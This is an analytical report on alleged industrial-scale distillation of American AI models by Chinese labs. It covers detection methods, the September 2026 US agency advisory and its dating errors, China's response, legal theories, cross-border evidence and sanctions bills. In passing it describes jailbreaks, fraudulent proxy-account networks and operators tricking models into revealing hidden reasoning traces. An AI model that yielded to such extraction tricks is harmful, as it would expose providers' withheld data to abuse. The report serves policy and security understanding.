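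A model can also pick up traces of another model indirectly, by training on the output of a third. Thinking Machines, an American lab, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, Fortune reports. If K2.5 had learned from Claude, Inkling might carry traces of Claude even if Thinking Machines had never sent Claude a request. Marks can survive this kind of indirect training. *GenoTrace* (2026) trained a student model of genetic sequences on the output of a model that had itself learned from marked output. It detected the mark in 95.3 per cent of tests, compared with 9.8 per cent when the original had no mark. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that a trait passed down a line of language models weakened sharply at the first step and then faded slowly over nine more generations.

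Two models can resemble each other without either having learned from the other, for instance if both labs trained on the same textbooks and maths solutions. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) controls for this with *shadow models*, which the auditor trains from the same starting model. Half learn from the teacher's answers and half from reference solutions to the same problems. Both groups gain the same knowledge, so any difference between them should come from the teacher. The auditor then checks which group the suspect resembles. Training shadow models for a model of K3's size would far exceed most auditors' budgets.

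A positive result from a well-controlled test would show that the suspect model learned, directly or through other models, from text the teacher generated, but not who collected that text. Corvid's engineers might have used fraudulent accounts, a vendor might have sold Corvid conversations it had obtained honestly, or Corvid might have trained on another lab's model. Only the use of fraudulent accounts would clearly involve Corvid in breaking the provider's terms. Even a perfect match between K3 and Fable would support only the first half of what Kratsios alleged, and proof of the covert platform would have to come from accounts, servers or people.

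### What Chinese researchers publish themselves

Some evidence of distillation comes from documents written by the people who did it, and can be found without a provider's logs or a test of the model. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for an article that The Straits Times ran in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Reuters found that distilling American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use.

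The papers name the teacher model, the student model and sometimes the amount of data. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini and producing 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then training a smaller model to make such plans.

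This is stronger evidence of who collected the data than any resemblance between models. A paper by Alibaba staff about training Alibaba's models ties the work to the company, and the researchers had little reason to invent it. But it does not establish misuse. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and a paper may not say what access the researchers had or what they had agreed to. Academic work on a few thousand answers is also far smaller than the campaigns of millions of exchanges that Anthropic alleged.

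A lab that knew it was breaking a provider's rules would be unlikely to describe its fraudulent accounts in a paper, so published documents probably show the uses that researchers thought acceptable. Reuters's examples all involve OpenAI's models, and they do not show whether K3 learned from Fable. They do show that some Chinese institutions routinely used American models' answers, which makes a claim of this kind more plausible in general but is not evidence against any particular lab.

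The review also bears on whether the Chinese state is responsible. Reuters found that government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through industry but do not instruct companies to distil American models. One of these documents is a national manufacturing policy that eight agencies issued in January 2026. On Healey's scale of state involvement, this amounts to encouraging a technique, which falls well short of directing anyone to take Claude's answers through false accounts.

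## The US government's advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, two months before Reuters reported on those documents, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A. It accused six Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu.

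### The April memo named nobody

The White House had made the general accusation on 23 April, in a memorandum to federal agencies known as NSTM-4. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, quotes its central claim that foreign entities "principally based in China" were distilling American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The White House acknowledged in the memo that the resulting models fall short of the originals. The memo named no company, according to Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026).

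According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), the government promised in the memo to tell American AI companies about the tactics and actors involved, help companies coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the State Department reportedly told American diplomats on 24 April, soon after the White House memo, to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. Anthropic had accused the same three labs in February. The White House may have left them out of the memo because President Trump was due in Beijing the following month. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* suggested the accusation could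 complicate that trip. But the September advisory came out about two weeks before Xi Jinping's planned visit to Washington, so diplomatic caution had either faded or never been the reason.

### What the agencies alleged

For each company, the NSA, CISA and FBI named American models and the purpose of the distillation. The Z.AI entry below is based on Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*.

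| Company | Period | American models named | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Eighteen, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Training Kimi K3 (on Fable) and K2 (on GPT-4o) |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Improving its models' coding, customer service and image creation |
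| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus, Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Improving M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models and five GPT-5 versions | Improving Step 4's coding and ability to act as an agent |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Developing step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies also concluded that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, not a supplement to it, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is decent evidence that the labs wanted the data, but a lab could send ten million requests and still get most of its model's ability from its own pre-training and engineering. In the spring, Just Security had conceded that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular lab. The advisory includes nothing that would let a reader check its conclusion.

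The volume figure, "billions," is also vaguer than what the companies had already disclosed, since it could mean a few billion or several hundred billion. By September, Anthropic alone had attributed about 68 million exchanges to Chinese labs, and Interconnects had estimated that just two of the February campaigns used 150 to 400 billion tokens.

In the advisory's most quoted line, the agencies called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they offered no figure of their own. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 for a million tokens of GPT-4o's output. Ten billion tokens would have cost $100,000 at that price, and less through a reseller, which would hardly change the $5.6 million total. Perhaps the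 agencies meant what American companies had spent building the teacher models. A better reason to call the number misleading is that, according to DeepSeek's own technical report, it covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments.

### New claims and borrowed ones

Several details in the advisory were already public. SecureWorld reports that the agencies described MiniMax moving its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours and DeepSeek asking models to narrate the reasoning behind an answer. Both details appeared in Anthropic's February post. SecureWorld also reports that the agencies cited industry disclosures of proxy networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, which Anthropic had described in February. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies listed agentic reasoning,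 coding and data analysis, and computer vision among Moonshot's targets, which closely follows Anthropic's list for that company.

The starting date also has a precedent. Just Security reports that Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek pulling large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024.

The government's agreement on these points adds little if the government relied on the companies' published accounts. Its agreement would be a useful second opinion if, for example, an FBI analyst had read Anthropic's logs and agreed with the company's interpretation, but readers can't tell from the advisory whether that happened.

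Other claims go beyond what companies had published. StepFun did not appear in Anthropic's February post, its letter about Alibaba or OpenAI's memo to Congress. The agencies described StepFun employees sharing pools of accounts, with software balancing sessions across the accounts. They dated Alibaba's distillation to late 2025, months before the campaign described in Anthropic's letter. They also covered four American developers at once, including Google, which had not named a Chinese lab, and xAI, the maker of Grok.

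Some of the advisory's details would be hard to learn from a provider's logs. The logs could show that Moonshot's accounts used GPT-4o, but not that the answers went into K2. The agencies also wrote that the companies had built systems to judge the quality of incoming answers and so detect a provider's countermeasures, but a provider would see only the requests. Such knowledge suggests an informant, intercepted messages, or documents from inside a company. The agencies could also have guessed that these systems existed from the accounts' behaviour, since accounts that stop asking questions soon after a provider degrades its answers probably belong to someone who is checking them.

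### Evidence, sources and confidence

The agencies presented their claims about each company as fact. They gave no network addresses, account details, request counts for individual companies or samples of training data, and did not say whether a claim came from a provider, an intelligence source or a public document. They also gave no confidence level for any of the six attributions. The section on Moonshot, for example, makes its claims about GPT-4o and Fable with equal certainty, although the evidence for two models released two years apart is unlikely to be equally good.

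The agencies hedged only on the role of the Chinese state, which they judged was "likely" aware. On the ODNI scale, "likely" leaves at least a one-in-five chance that Beijing was unaware. It is unclear whether the agencies used the word in that sense, especially since CISA is not an intelligence agency.

Awareness is also a weak finding, and would be compatible with the lower levels of Healey's scale of state involvement. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stressed that being aware of an activity is not the same as directing it, while CyberScoop paraphrased the passage as tacit encouragement, a stronger claim than the agencies made. The agencies did not specify which part of the Chinese government knew, or since when. The date matters because Chinese officials were certainly aware of the allegation from April, when Washington sent Beijing a formal message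 about distillation, so the main uncertainty is what they knew before then.

The government has good reasons to withhold evidence. Publishing an intercepted message would alert its author, who could then change channels, and an informant inside a small engineering team could be easy to identify. Account records contain customers' personal data, and a detailed account of how a provider detected one campaign would help the next avoid detection. The government may also want to keep its file for later use, since, according to Just Security, sanctions and trade listings rest on undisclosed records that often include classified intelligence. The agencies could still brief the affected providers privately, as promised in the April memo.

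None of this explains the missing confidence levels. American agencies routinely publish a judgement with "moderate confidence" and keep the sources secret.

The indicators the agencies did publish are patterns of behaviour. Help Net Security lists round-the-clock use without idle periods, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, unusual ratios of subscription to API use, accounts that act in sync, and sudden changes in identifying metadata. A transfer station would show most of these signs even if none of its customers were AI labs, and a programmer who leaves a coding agent running overnight can produce the first two. A provider can use the list to decide which accounts to examine, but not to establish that an account belongs to StepFun.

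The agencies recommended that providers detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, and limit the damage. They also recommended subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, which could give ordinary customers worse answers too. Finally, they recommended that providers share intelligence with other providers, cloud platforms and aggregators. SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not say who would convene this sharing or what legal protection participants would need. Competing companies had been asking about this since the spring.

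### Twelve teachers for DeepSeek

Readers without security clearance can still check whether the models existed when the labs supposedly distilled them. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

| Model, as the agencies list it | Public release | Out before R1? | Out by the end of June 2025? |
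|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" | No models with these names; GPT-4.1 mini and nano came out in April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
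| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

Grok 4 came out on 9 July, which a generous reader could call mid-2025. It is much harder to describe Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 as mid-2025 releases. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* names GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 3.7 as the leading models of late spring 2025, which fits these release dates. The agencies' sentence is therefore wrong as written.

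The most likely explanation is that the end date is wrong. DeepSeek kept the V3 name for later versions and released V3.2 in December 2025, late enough for all twelve models to have contributed. Someone may also have merged lists from different periods. Early access to unreleased models is possible in principle, but a provider is unlikely to have offered it to a Chinese lab, and Sonnet 4.5 was released three months after June.

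The error mainly weakens the claim about the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, but it does not clear the company. At least nine of the twelve models came out too late to have been used to train R1, even if "GPT-4 Mini" means GPT-4o mini, from July 2024. The remaining models are OpenAI's, which were the subject of the suspicions that OpenAI and Microsoft voiced in January 2025. The same applies to the $5.6 million figure, which describes V3, from December 2024. Anyone who cites the advisory as proof that DeepSeek built R1 on Claude has the dates wrong, and the agencies are partly responsible.

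The lists for MiniMax and Moonshot have smaller problems. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so Gemini 3 Pro could have helped only with M2's successors. Moonshot's list of eighteen models includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, a nickname for the same model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for free in August 2025 for anyone to download and adapt. *Is China Stealing American AI?*, a Wall Street Journal explainer republished by Hindustan Times, describes distilling such open models as widely accepted, so GPT-oss-20b seems out of place on a list of extracted proprietary capabilities. The lists for Alibaba and StepFun fit their dates.

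The advisory's lists contain nicknames, duplicates and models that never existed, which suggests that the agencies compiled the lists from several sources, perhaps including a reseller's catalog or somebody's notes. A provider's log would have recorded one exact identifier for each model. The document is marked version 1.0, and correcting the dates would not have revealed any secrets.

### Fable 5 and Kimi K3

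The agencies wrote that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, repeating the accusation that Kratsios had made seven weeks earlier. In July Moonshot had replied that only 37 days separated the two releases, while its employee Randy Xian had counted 15. Both counts are reasonable, since the first runs from Fable's original release and the second from its return. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable three days after its release, and *Kimi K3 vs Fable 5* (Bartak, 2026) puts its absence at 19 days. Together these periods account for the 22-day difference between the counts. Fable was therefore released around 9 June, withdrawn around 12 June and restored around 1 July, and K3 followed on 16 July.

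That left about 18 days in which Moonshot could have collected Fable's answers before K3's launch. Anthropic's figure of more than 23 million Moonshot exchanges between May and July averages about 250,000 a day. At that rate, 18 days would yield 4.5 million exchanges if every one had gone to Fable, which nobody has alleged. Even a tenth of that would be a substantial set of examples. Training on the answers and testing the result in the two weeks after Fable returned would have been harder than collecting them. There was still time for a late round of fine-tuning, and the agencies list fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the purposes of Moonshot's distillation. The dates therefore make this claim possible, unlike the one about DeepSeek.

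Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), published the same month, states that its cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and that Anthropic found "no malicious activity" on Fable or on Mythos, a related model. That statement probably covers only cyberattacks, because it comes in a discussion of them and credits safeguards against harmful cyber tasks. If it also covers distillation, it is hard to reconcile with the advisory, because the company best placed to see Moonshot using Fable had not seen it. Anthropic also reported that seven Chinese labs had distilled its "generally available models", according to Kobie, and Fable is one of those models.

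Outside analysts mostly accept that some distillation happened but doubt that it explains much. Zvi thought that what K3 gained from Claude probably came largely from Fable, but noted that an unofficial estimate of K3's abilities put it exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, about where a model of its size would be expected. OpenAI has an interest in blaming distillation, but Dean Ball, an executive there, is among those who think it may have helped Chinese companies earlier without being the main cause of their recent advances, the Wall Street Journal explainer reports.

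### The reply from Beijing

China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 9 September, calling the accusation "baseless and without legal basis", according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique and repeated the accusation of double standards it had made that summer. It objected to security agencies siding with particular companies in a commercial matter. It also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese firms, according to the translation in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

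Distillation is a common technique, but that does not rebut the accusation about false accounts and disguised traffic, which the agencies had been careful to separate from ordinary distillation. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the usual boundary depends on purpose, and that AI companies' outputs are widely seen as fair material for researchers who are not building a commercial competitor. The double-standards argument has a similar gap, because American firms that distil Chinese models generally use open ones, whose makers published them for reuse.

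The ministry's objection to the terms of service came closer to the actual dispute. It called the geographical restrictions in some American user agreements unfair and accused the agencies of endorsing them. If the restrictions are illegitimate, evading them looks less like fraud. Few American lawyers would accept that they are illegitimate, since a company can normally choose its customers. The ministry's complaint about legal basis also has some support. A Chinese compliance specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) said that neither country's law clearly defines distillation, and some specialists told the Wall Street Journal that using a closed model's answers is probably not theft.

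Chen and Li (2026) complained in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory offered no evidence. That is a fair criticism of the published text. Neither they nor the ministry pointed out that several of DeepSeek's alleged teacher models did not yet exist, which would have been a much stronger rebuttal. The ministry also did not deny any specific item in the advisory.

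### Who the naming reached

The six companies gave no public sign that the advisory had affected them. None of them responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Chen and Li cite data from the model-routing service OpenRouter, in which Chinese models had drawn more weekly use than American ones for 19 weeks in a row. The data end on 6 September, two days before the advisory, so they cannot show whether customers left. The labs also had little to lose from the accusation, because Anthropic already barred them from Claude and three of them had faced the same accusation since February.

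Uren had predicted as much in May. He thought the measures in the April memo were reasonable but too similar to those that had failed to stop 20 years of Chinese intellectual-property theft. He argued that the labs would work around them because the technology was so valuable. The September advisory went further than the memo only by naming companies. It discussed no specific sanctions, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already threatened them in July.

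Beijing reacted within a day, mostly repeating arguments it had used in the summer. It threatened countermeasures but also offered talks. AP expected AI to come up when Trump met Xi later that month (*China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026), and the advisory may have given American negotiators something to raise at the meeting.

Naming the accused companies probably mattered most in the United States, where companies disagree about how hard to press the issue. In July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed an open letter asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection, Caixin Global reports. A firm that builds its product on Kimi or Qwen now has to consider a formal FBI accusation against its supplier, where before it had only accusations from the supplier's competitors. The advisory supported providers such as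 Anthropic, which had made most of these accusations first, and gave them official advice to cite when they alter the answers they give a suspect or ask a cloud platform for help.

OpenAI, too, may have found it easier to link part of the July campaign to Moonshot's associates three weeks later, once three government agencies had named the company.

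## Sanctions and evidence across the US-China border

The three agencies accused six Chinese companies in September without announcing charges or penalties. In April, the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China had recommended referring such cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. A prosecutor would have to show that the labs had broken a law, using evidence that a court would accept. Distillation is not itself illegal, according to The Straits Times' article on Chinese research papers, so a case would have to rest on how a lab got the model's answers.

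### Which laws might apply

Breach of contract is the simplest claim. Suppose Corvid, the invented lab from earlier examples, opens 400 accounts under false names, pays every bill and trains a rival model on the answers. Whoever opened the accounts accepted terms that forbid this. The provider would still have to prove that Corvid was behind the accounts and trained on the answers, and how much the provider lost. Because the bills were paid, its loss is the business that Corvid's model took away, which depends on how much the answers improved that model. If Corvid bought its access from a reseller, it may never have accepted the terms.

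Corvid's lawyers could also attack the contract term. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data, a firm that copies public web pages. One reason was that X was using its contract to get something close to copyright over posts it did not own. Providers face a similar objection if they claim lasting control over answers they have sold.

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids obtaining information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Just Security's suggestion that the Act covers distillation is open to the objection that the provider opened the accounts and answered the questions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a police sergeant who had searched a licence-plate database for money. He had broken the rules on using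 the database, but he was entitled to search it, so he had not exceeded his access. On that reasoning, a customer who is allowed to ask Claude questions does not break this law by training on the replies. The Court left open whether a contract alone can set the limits of access, which matters where a provider's terms exclude Chinese companies.

Banning a user strengthens the provider's legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures had acted without authorisation by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network addresses. Breaking the terms of use alone would not have been enough. Anthropic accused Moonshot by name in February 2026, so any access that Moonshot arranged afterwards looks more like Power Ventures' conduct, although Anthropic made the accusation in a blog post rather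 than a letter. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the later accounts were Moonshot's.

Wire fraud, which covers lies told over a network to obtain money or property, may be the best fit. Corvid's strongest defence seems to be that the provider was paid in full. But in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a contractor who had lied to win repair work, whether or not the customer lost money. A lab that hid its identity to get an account did something similar. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that a model's answers count as property and identify the person who lied. A lab that bought from a transfer station might never have told the provider anything.

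Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it. An AI model's individual answers are not secret, because the provider sells them to any customer it accepts. A provider could argue that the secret is the model's overall ability and that a lab takes it by collecting millions of answers. A federal appeals court accepted a related idea in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), where software had copied millions of insurance quotes from a website. The court held that although anyone could look up one quote, copying enough of them could amount to taking the secret database that produced them. The comparison is imperfect because a model is not a database of its answers.

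Hidden reasoning traces are a better candidate for protection because providers withhold them. The operators that OpenAI caught in July had to trick its models into revealing them. Economic espionage, the most serious trade-secret offence, also requires proof that the defendant intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or its agents, or knew that it would. The agencies' judgement that Beijing was "likely" aware of the campaigns does not address what the labs' staff intended.

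Copyright gives Anthropic the weakest claim against a distiller. It requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and Anthropic's commercial terms give the customer whatever rights exist in the model's answers. Anthropic owns the copyright in its own code, but a distiller never receives that code.

Export law could avoid some of these problems. Anthropic withdrew Fable in June because the Commerce Department had restricted foreigners' use of it and of Mythos, as Eastland reported at the time. Under such a restriction, a prosecutor could focus on who used the model without having to prove what they did with the answers. The drawback is that lawful customers can lose access too, as all of Fable's did in June.

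### Evidence held in China

Under nearly all these laws, the missing proof is inside China, and might be an invoice, a manager's instruction, a transfer station's customer database or the training data. American prosecutors can ask for it through mutual legal assistance, a formal process in which one state gathers evidence for another's criminal case. The two countries have had an agreement since 2001, with requests handled by the US Justice Department and China's Ministry of Justice. Either country may refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. China has defended distillation, and it could easily treat an investigation of its leading AI labs as a matter of national interest. The agreement covers only criminal cases, so a provider suing for breach of contract cannot use it.

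A Moonshot employee who wanted to help could not lawfully email the documents to the FBI. China's 2018 law on international criminal assistance and its 2021 Data Security Law bar people and companies in China from giving evidence or stored data to foreign law enforcement without official approval.

American courts have sometimes bypassed the agreement. In 2019 an appeals court upheld daily fines against three Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records in an inquiry into North Korea's finances. The courts accepted the US government's view that a request to Beijing would probably fail. Moonshot would have less reason to fear an American fine than the banks, which had branches or accounts in the United States that gave judges leverage over them.

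Two international treaties on cybercrime add little. The Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention requires its members to outlaw hacking, preserve data quickly at one another's request and keep a contact point open around the clock. The United States is a member, but China is not and has none of these duties. China signed the UN convention against cybercrime at its opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not, and the convention takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it. Its members must help one another collect electronic evidence of serious crimes, defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. They may still refuse if the conduct is not a crime under their own law, so the question of whether distillation is a crime would come up again.

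The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American companies to give investigators the data they control when served with a valid warrant, even if the data is stored abroad. Amazon, for example, could not withhold a Bedrock customer's records on the grounds that they were on a server in Singapore. The act doesn't help investigators get data from a Chinese company outside the reach of American courts. A separate part of the act allows the United States to sign agreements that let each side's investigators request data directly from the other's companies. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but China does not.

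US investigators are more likely to get some of the evidence when a reseller is in a third country. Poison Claude's server was in Mumbai, and India has had a legal assistance treaty with the United States since 2005. Hostinger, which hosted the server, is a Lithuanian company, and Lithuania is a party to the Budapest Convention. Indian police could copy the server, and Lithuanian authorities could ask Hostinger who paid for it. Moonshot's alleged relay accounts mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and Japan has a treaty with the United States and is also a party to the convention. But a network address in Japan may belong to a hacked household device, such as a television, rather than to the person using the account.

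The reseller's own conduct also makes a legal request easier to grant. Japanese or Indian authorities might hesitate over whether distillation is a crime, but using stolen payment cards or forged identity documents is a crime almost everywhere. Investigators in a card-fraud case could seize a transfer station's server and find in its database a customer that sends 200,000 requests a day. If the operator kept records, they might also find a chat handle, a payment reference and the full text of the requests, which is far more than the provider's log could supply. To identify the person who used the handle, however, they would probably have to go back to a payment company in China. The operator, who may live in Shenzhen and rent the server in Singapore, could also erase it before a legal request arrived.

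### The talks in Chengdu

The Chinese authorities can collect this evidence without anyone's permission. They can enter a lab's offices, question its managers and order WeChat to identify a payer. At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned them that some collection of American models' output could amount to intellectual-property theft, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on three people familiar with the discussions. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to such theft, but made no concrete commitments. China's internet regulator did not respond to Reuters.

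The offer is narrower than it sounds because, if US law is as uncertain as it appears, a lab that paid for its answers under a false name may have broken a contract and perhaps committed fraud without stealing intellectual property. Chinese law might suit the complaint better. A revised law against unfair competition, in force since October 2025, forbids businesses to use fraud or evade technical protections to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. But an American provider that refuses to serve China would have to persuade Chinese officials or judges to protect it under that law, and no such case has tested the law.

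To hold Beijing to its offer, Washington would also need to give it evidence, and the reasons for not publishing that evidence are even stronger reasons not to share it with the Chinese government. Even a provider's logs, the easiest evidence to share, could contain the conversations of transfer-station customers like Wei, the invented programmer from Hangzhou, whose only offence was using a foreign chatbot. Some real users have presumably asked Claude about subjects that are dangerous to discuss in China.

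The two governments may also want different things from a settlement. The American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this, saying that engineering, algorithms and data also mattered. A Chinese crackdown on fraudulent accounts might satisfy the providers without changing the gap much.

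Chinese developers recently asked their regulator, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection for training, according to one person familiar with the discussions. If the ministry answered, foreign officials would have a Chinese standard to cite, which they now lack. The ministry did not comment.

On 23 July, the same month as the talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that for covert campaigns that amounted to IP theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Officials on both sides had thus made theft the test for action, but neither side publicly explained what would count as theft.

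### DeepSeek and the list that Washington did not publish

Sanctions allow the US government to act before anyone settles these questions. The Commerce Department needs only reasonable cause to put a company on the Entity List, even if the company's conduct is not a crime. A committee of officials decides by majority vote, normally without telling the company first. The company can ask to be removed, but Congress has exempted these decisions from the law that businesses ordinarily use to challenge agencies in court.

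Reuters reported in June 2026 that the committee had approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025 (*US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, The Straits Times, 2026). The committee had also approved more than 100 other companies, including the memory-chip maker CXMT. The Commerce Department published none of these decisions. According to Reuters' sources, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the list, had sought since late 2025 to avoid adding Chinese companies for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. By June, the department had made no additions to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

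This decision is weak evidence about distillation. The committee acted before Anthropic and OpenAI published their accusations of February 2026. Reuters reported official complaints that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence services and had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in South-east Asia. Committee members may also have considered distillation, since OpenAI had voiced suspicions in January 2025, but nothing public shows that they did. The evidence does not support citing the approval as an official finding that DeepSeek copied American models.

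The delay also did harm unrelated to AI models. Several of the companies approved for listing had supplied parts of Russian drones recovered in Poland, one source told Reuters. American suppliers may not know of such firms and can keep selling to them until the listing is published. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, said trade policy was overshadowing a critical national-security tool. China's foreign ministry called the list an abuse of export controls meant to contain Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Spared For Now*.

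By mid-October, almost three months after Bessent's warning, the US government had still not listed any Chinese open-model developer over distillation (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*).

A listing may also achieve little. The department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation through AI, and in September 2026 the agencies accused the same company of distilling American models. A listing makes chips harder to buy but does not stop a lab from renting fraudulent accounts. Scarce chips may make a stronger model's answers more attractive, because an answer that took a lot of computing to produce can be reused many times as training data. According to Just Security, listed companies have also set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. A rule extending restrictions to firms at least half-owned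 by a listed company would have helped, but Washington had suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce.

### Two bills with the same test and different penalties

Congress has considered giving the government a procedure designed to address distillation. The House bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, comes from Republican Bill Huizenga and is backed by Democrat Sydney Kamlager-Dove. The Senate bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act, is from Republican Bill Hagerty and Democrat Andy Kim, who planned it in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill and introduced it separately in August.

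| | House bill | BLADE Act (Senate) |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the finding | Commerce Department with other agencies, after a committee amendment replaced the State Department | Commerce Department with other agencies |
| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | 180 days after enactment |
| Entity List | A committee votes on whether to add the company | The department must add the company |
| Freezing property | The president may do it | The president must do it |
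| Way out | The committee and president can decline to act | The president can waive either penalty after certifying to Congress that this serves the national interest |
| Position in early December 2026 | Approved 43 to 0 by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April | Introduced on 5 August, with the Senate Banking Committee |

Both bills require the department to make the same main finding, that a foreign company or person extracted without authorisation the capabilities of a closed American model in order to develop or improve another model. The department must also find that the extraction bypassed access controls, used fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or broke terms that specifically prohibit training other models.

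Under the bills, the department may infer the purpose of the extraction from circumstances such as the volume, pattern and timing of the activity, its concentration on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and any match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic described essentially the same clues in February. They are reasonable evidence that somebody was collecting training data, but the bills contain no equivalent guidance on identifying who did it. Neither bill specifies how certain the department must be before it names a company.

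The definitions cover much more than the big campaigns because they set no minimum number of requests. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, whose researchers trained a model on about 5,000 of o1's answers, would appear to fall under them if the researchers got those answers through a service that evaded OpenAI's restrictions on China. A start-up in Berlin that opened one account honestly and trained a competing assistant on the answers would also appear to qualify, because the bills cover foreigners outside China and Russia who carry out an extraction attack. Under the BLADE Act, the department would have to list either one after identifying it, unless the president issued a waiver.

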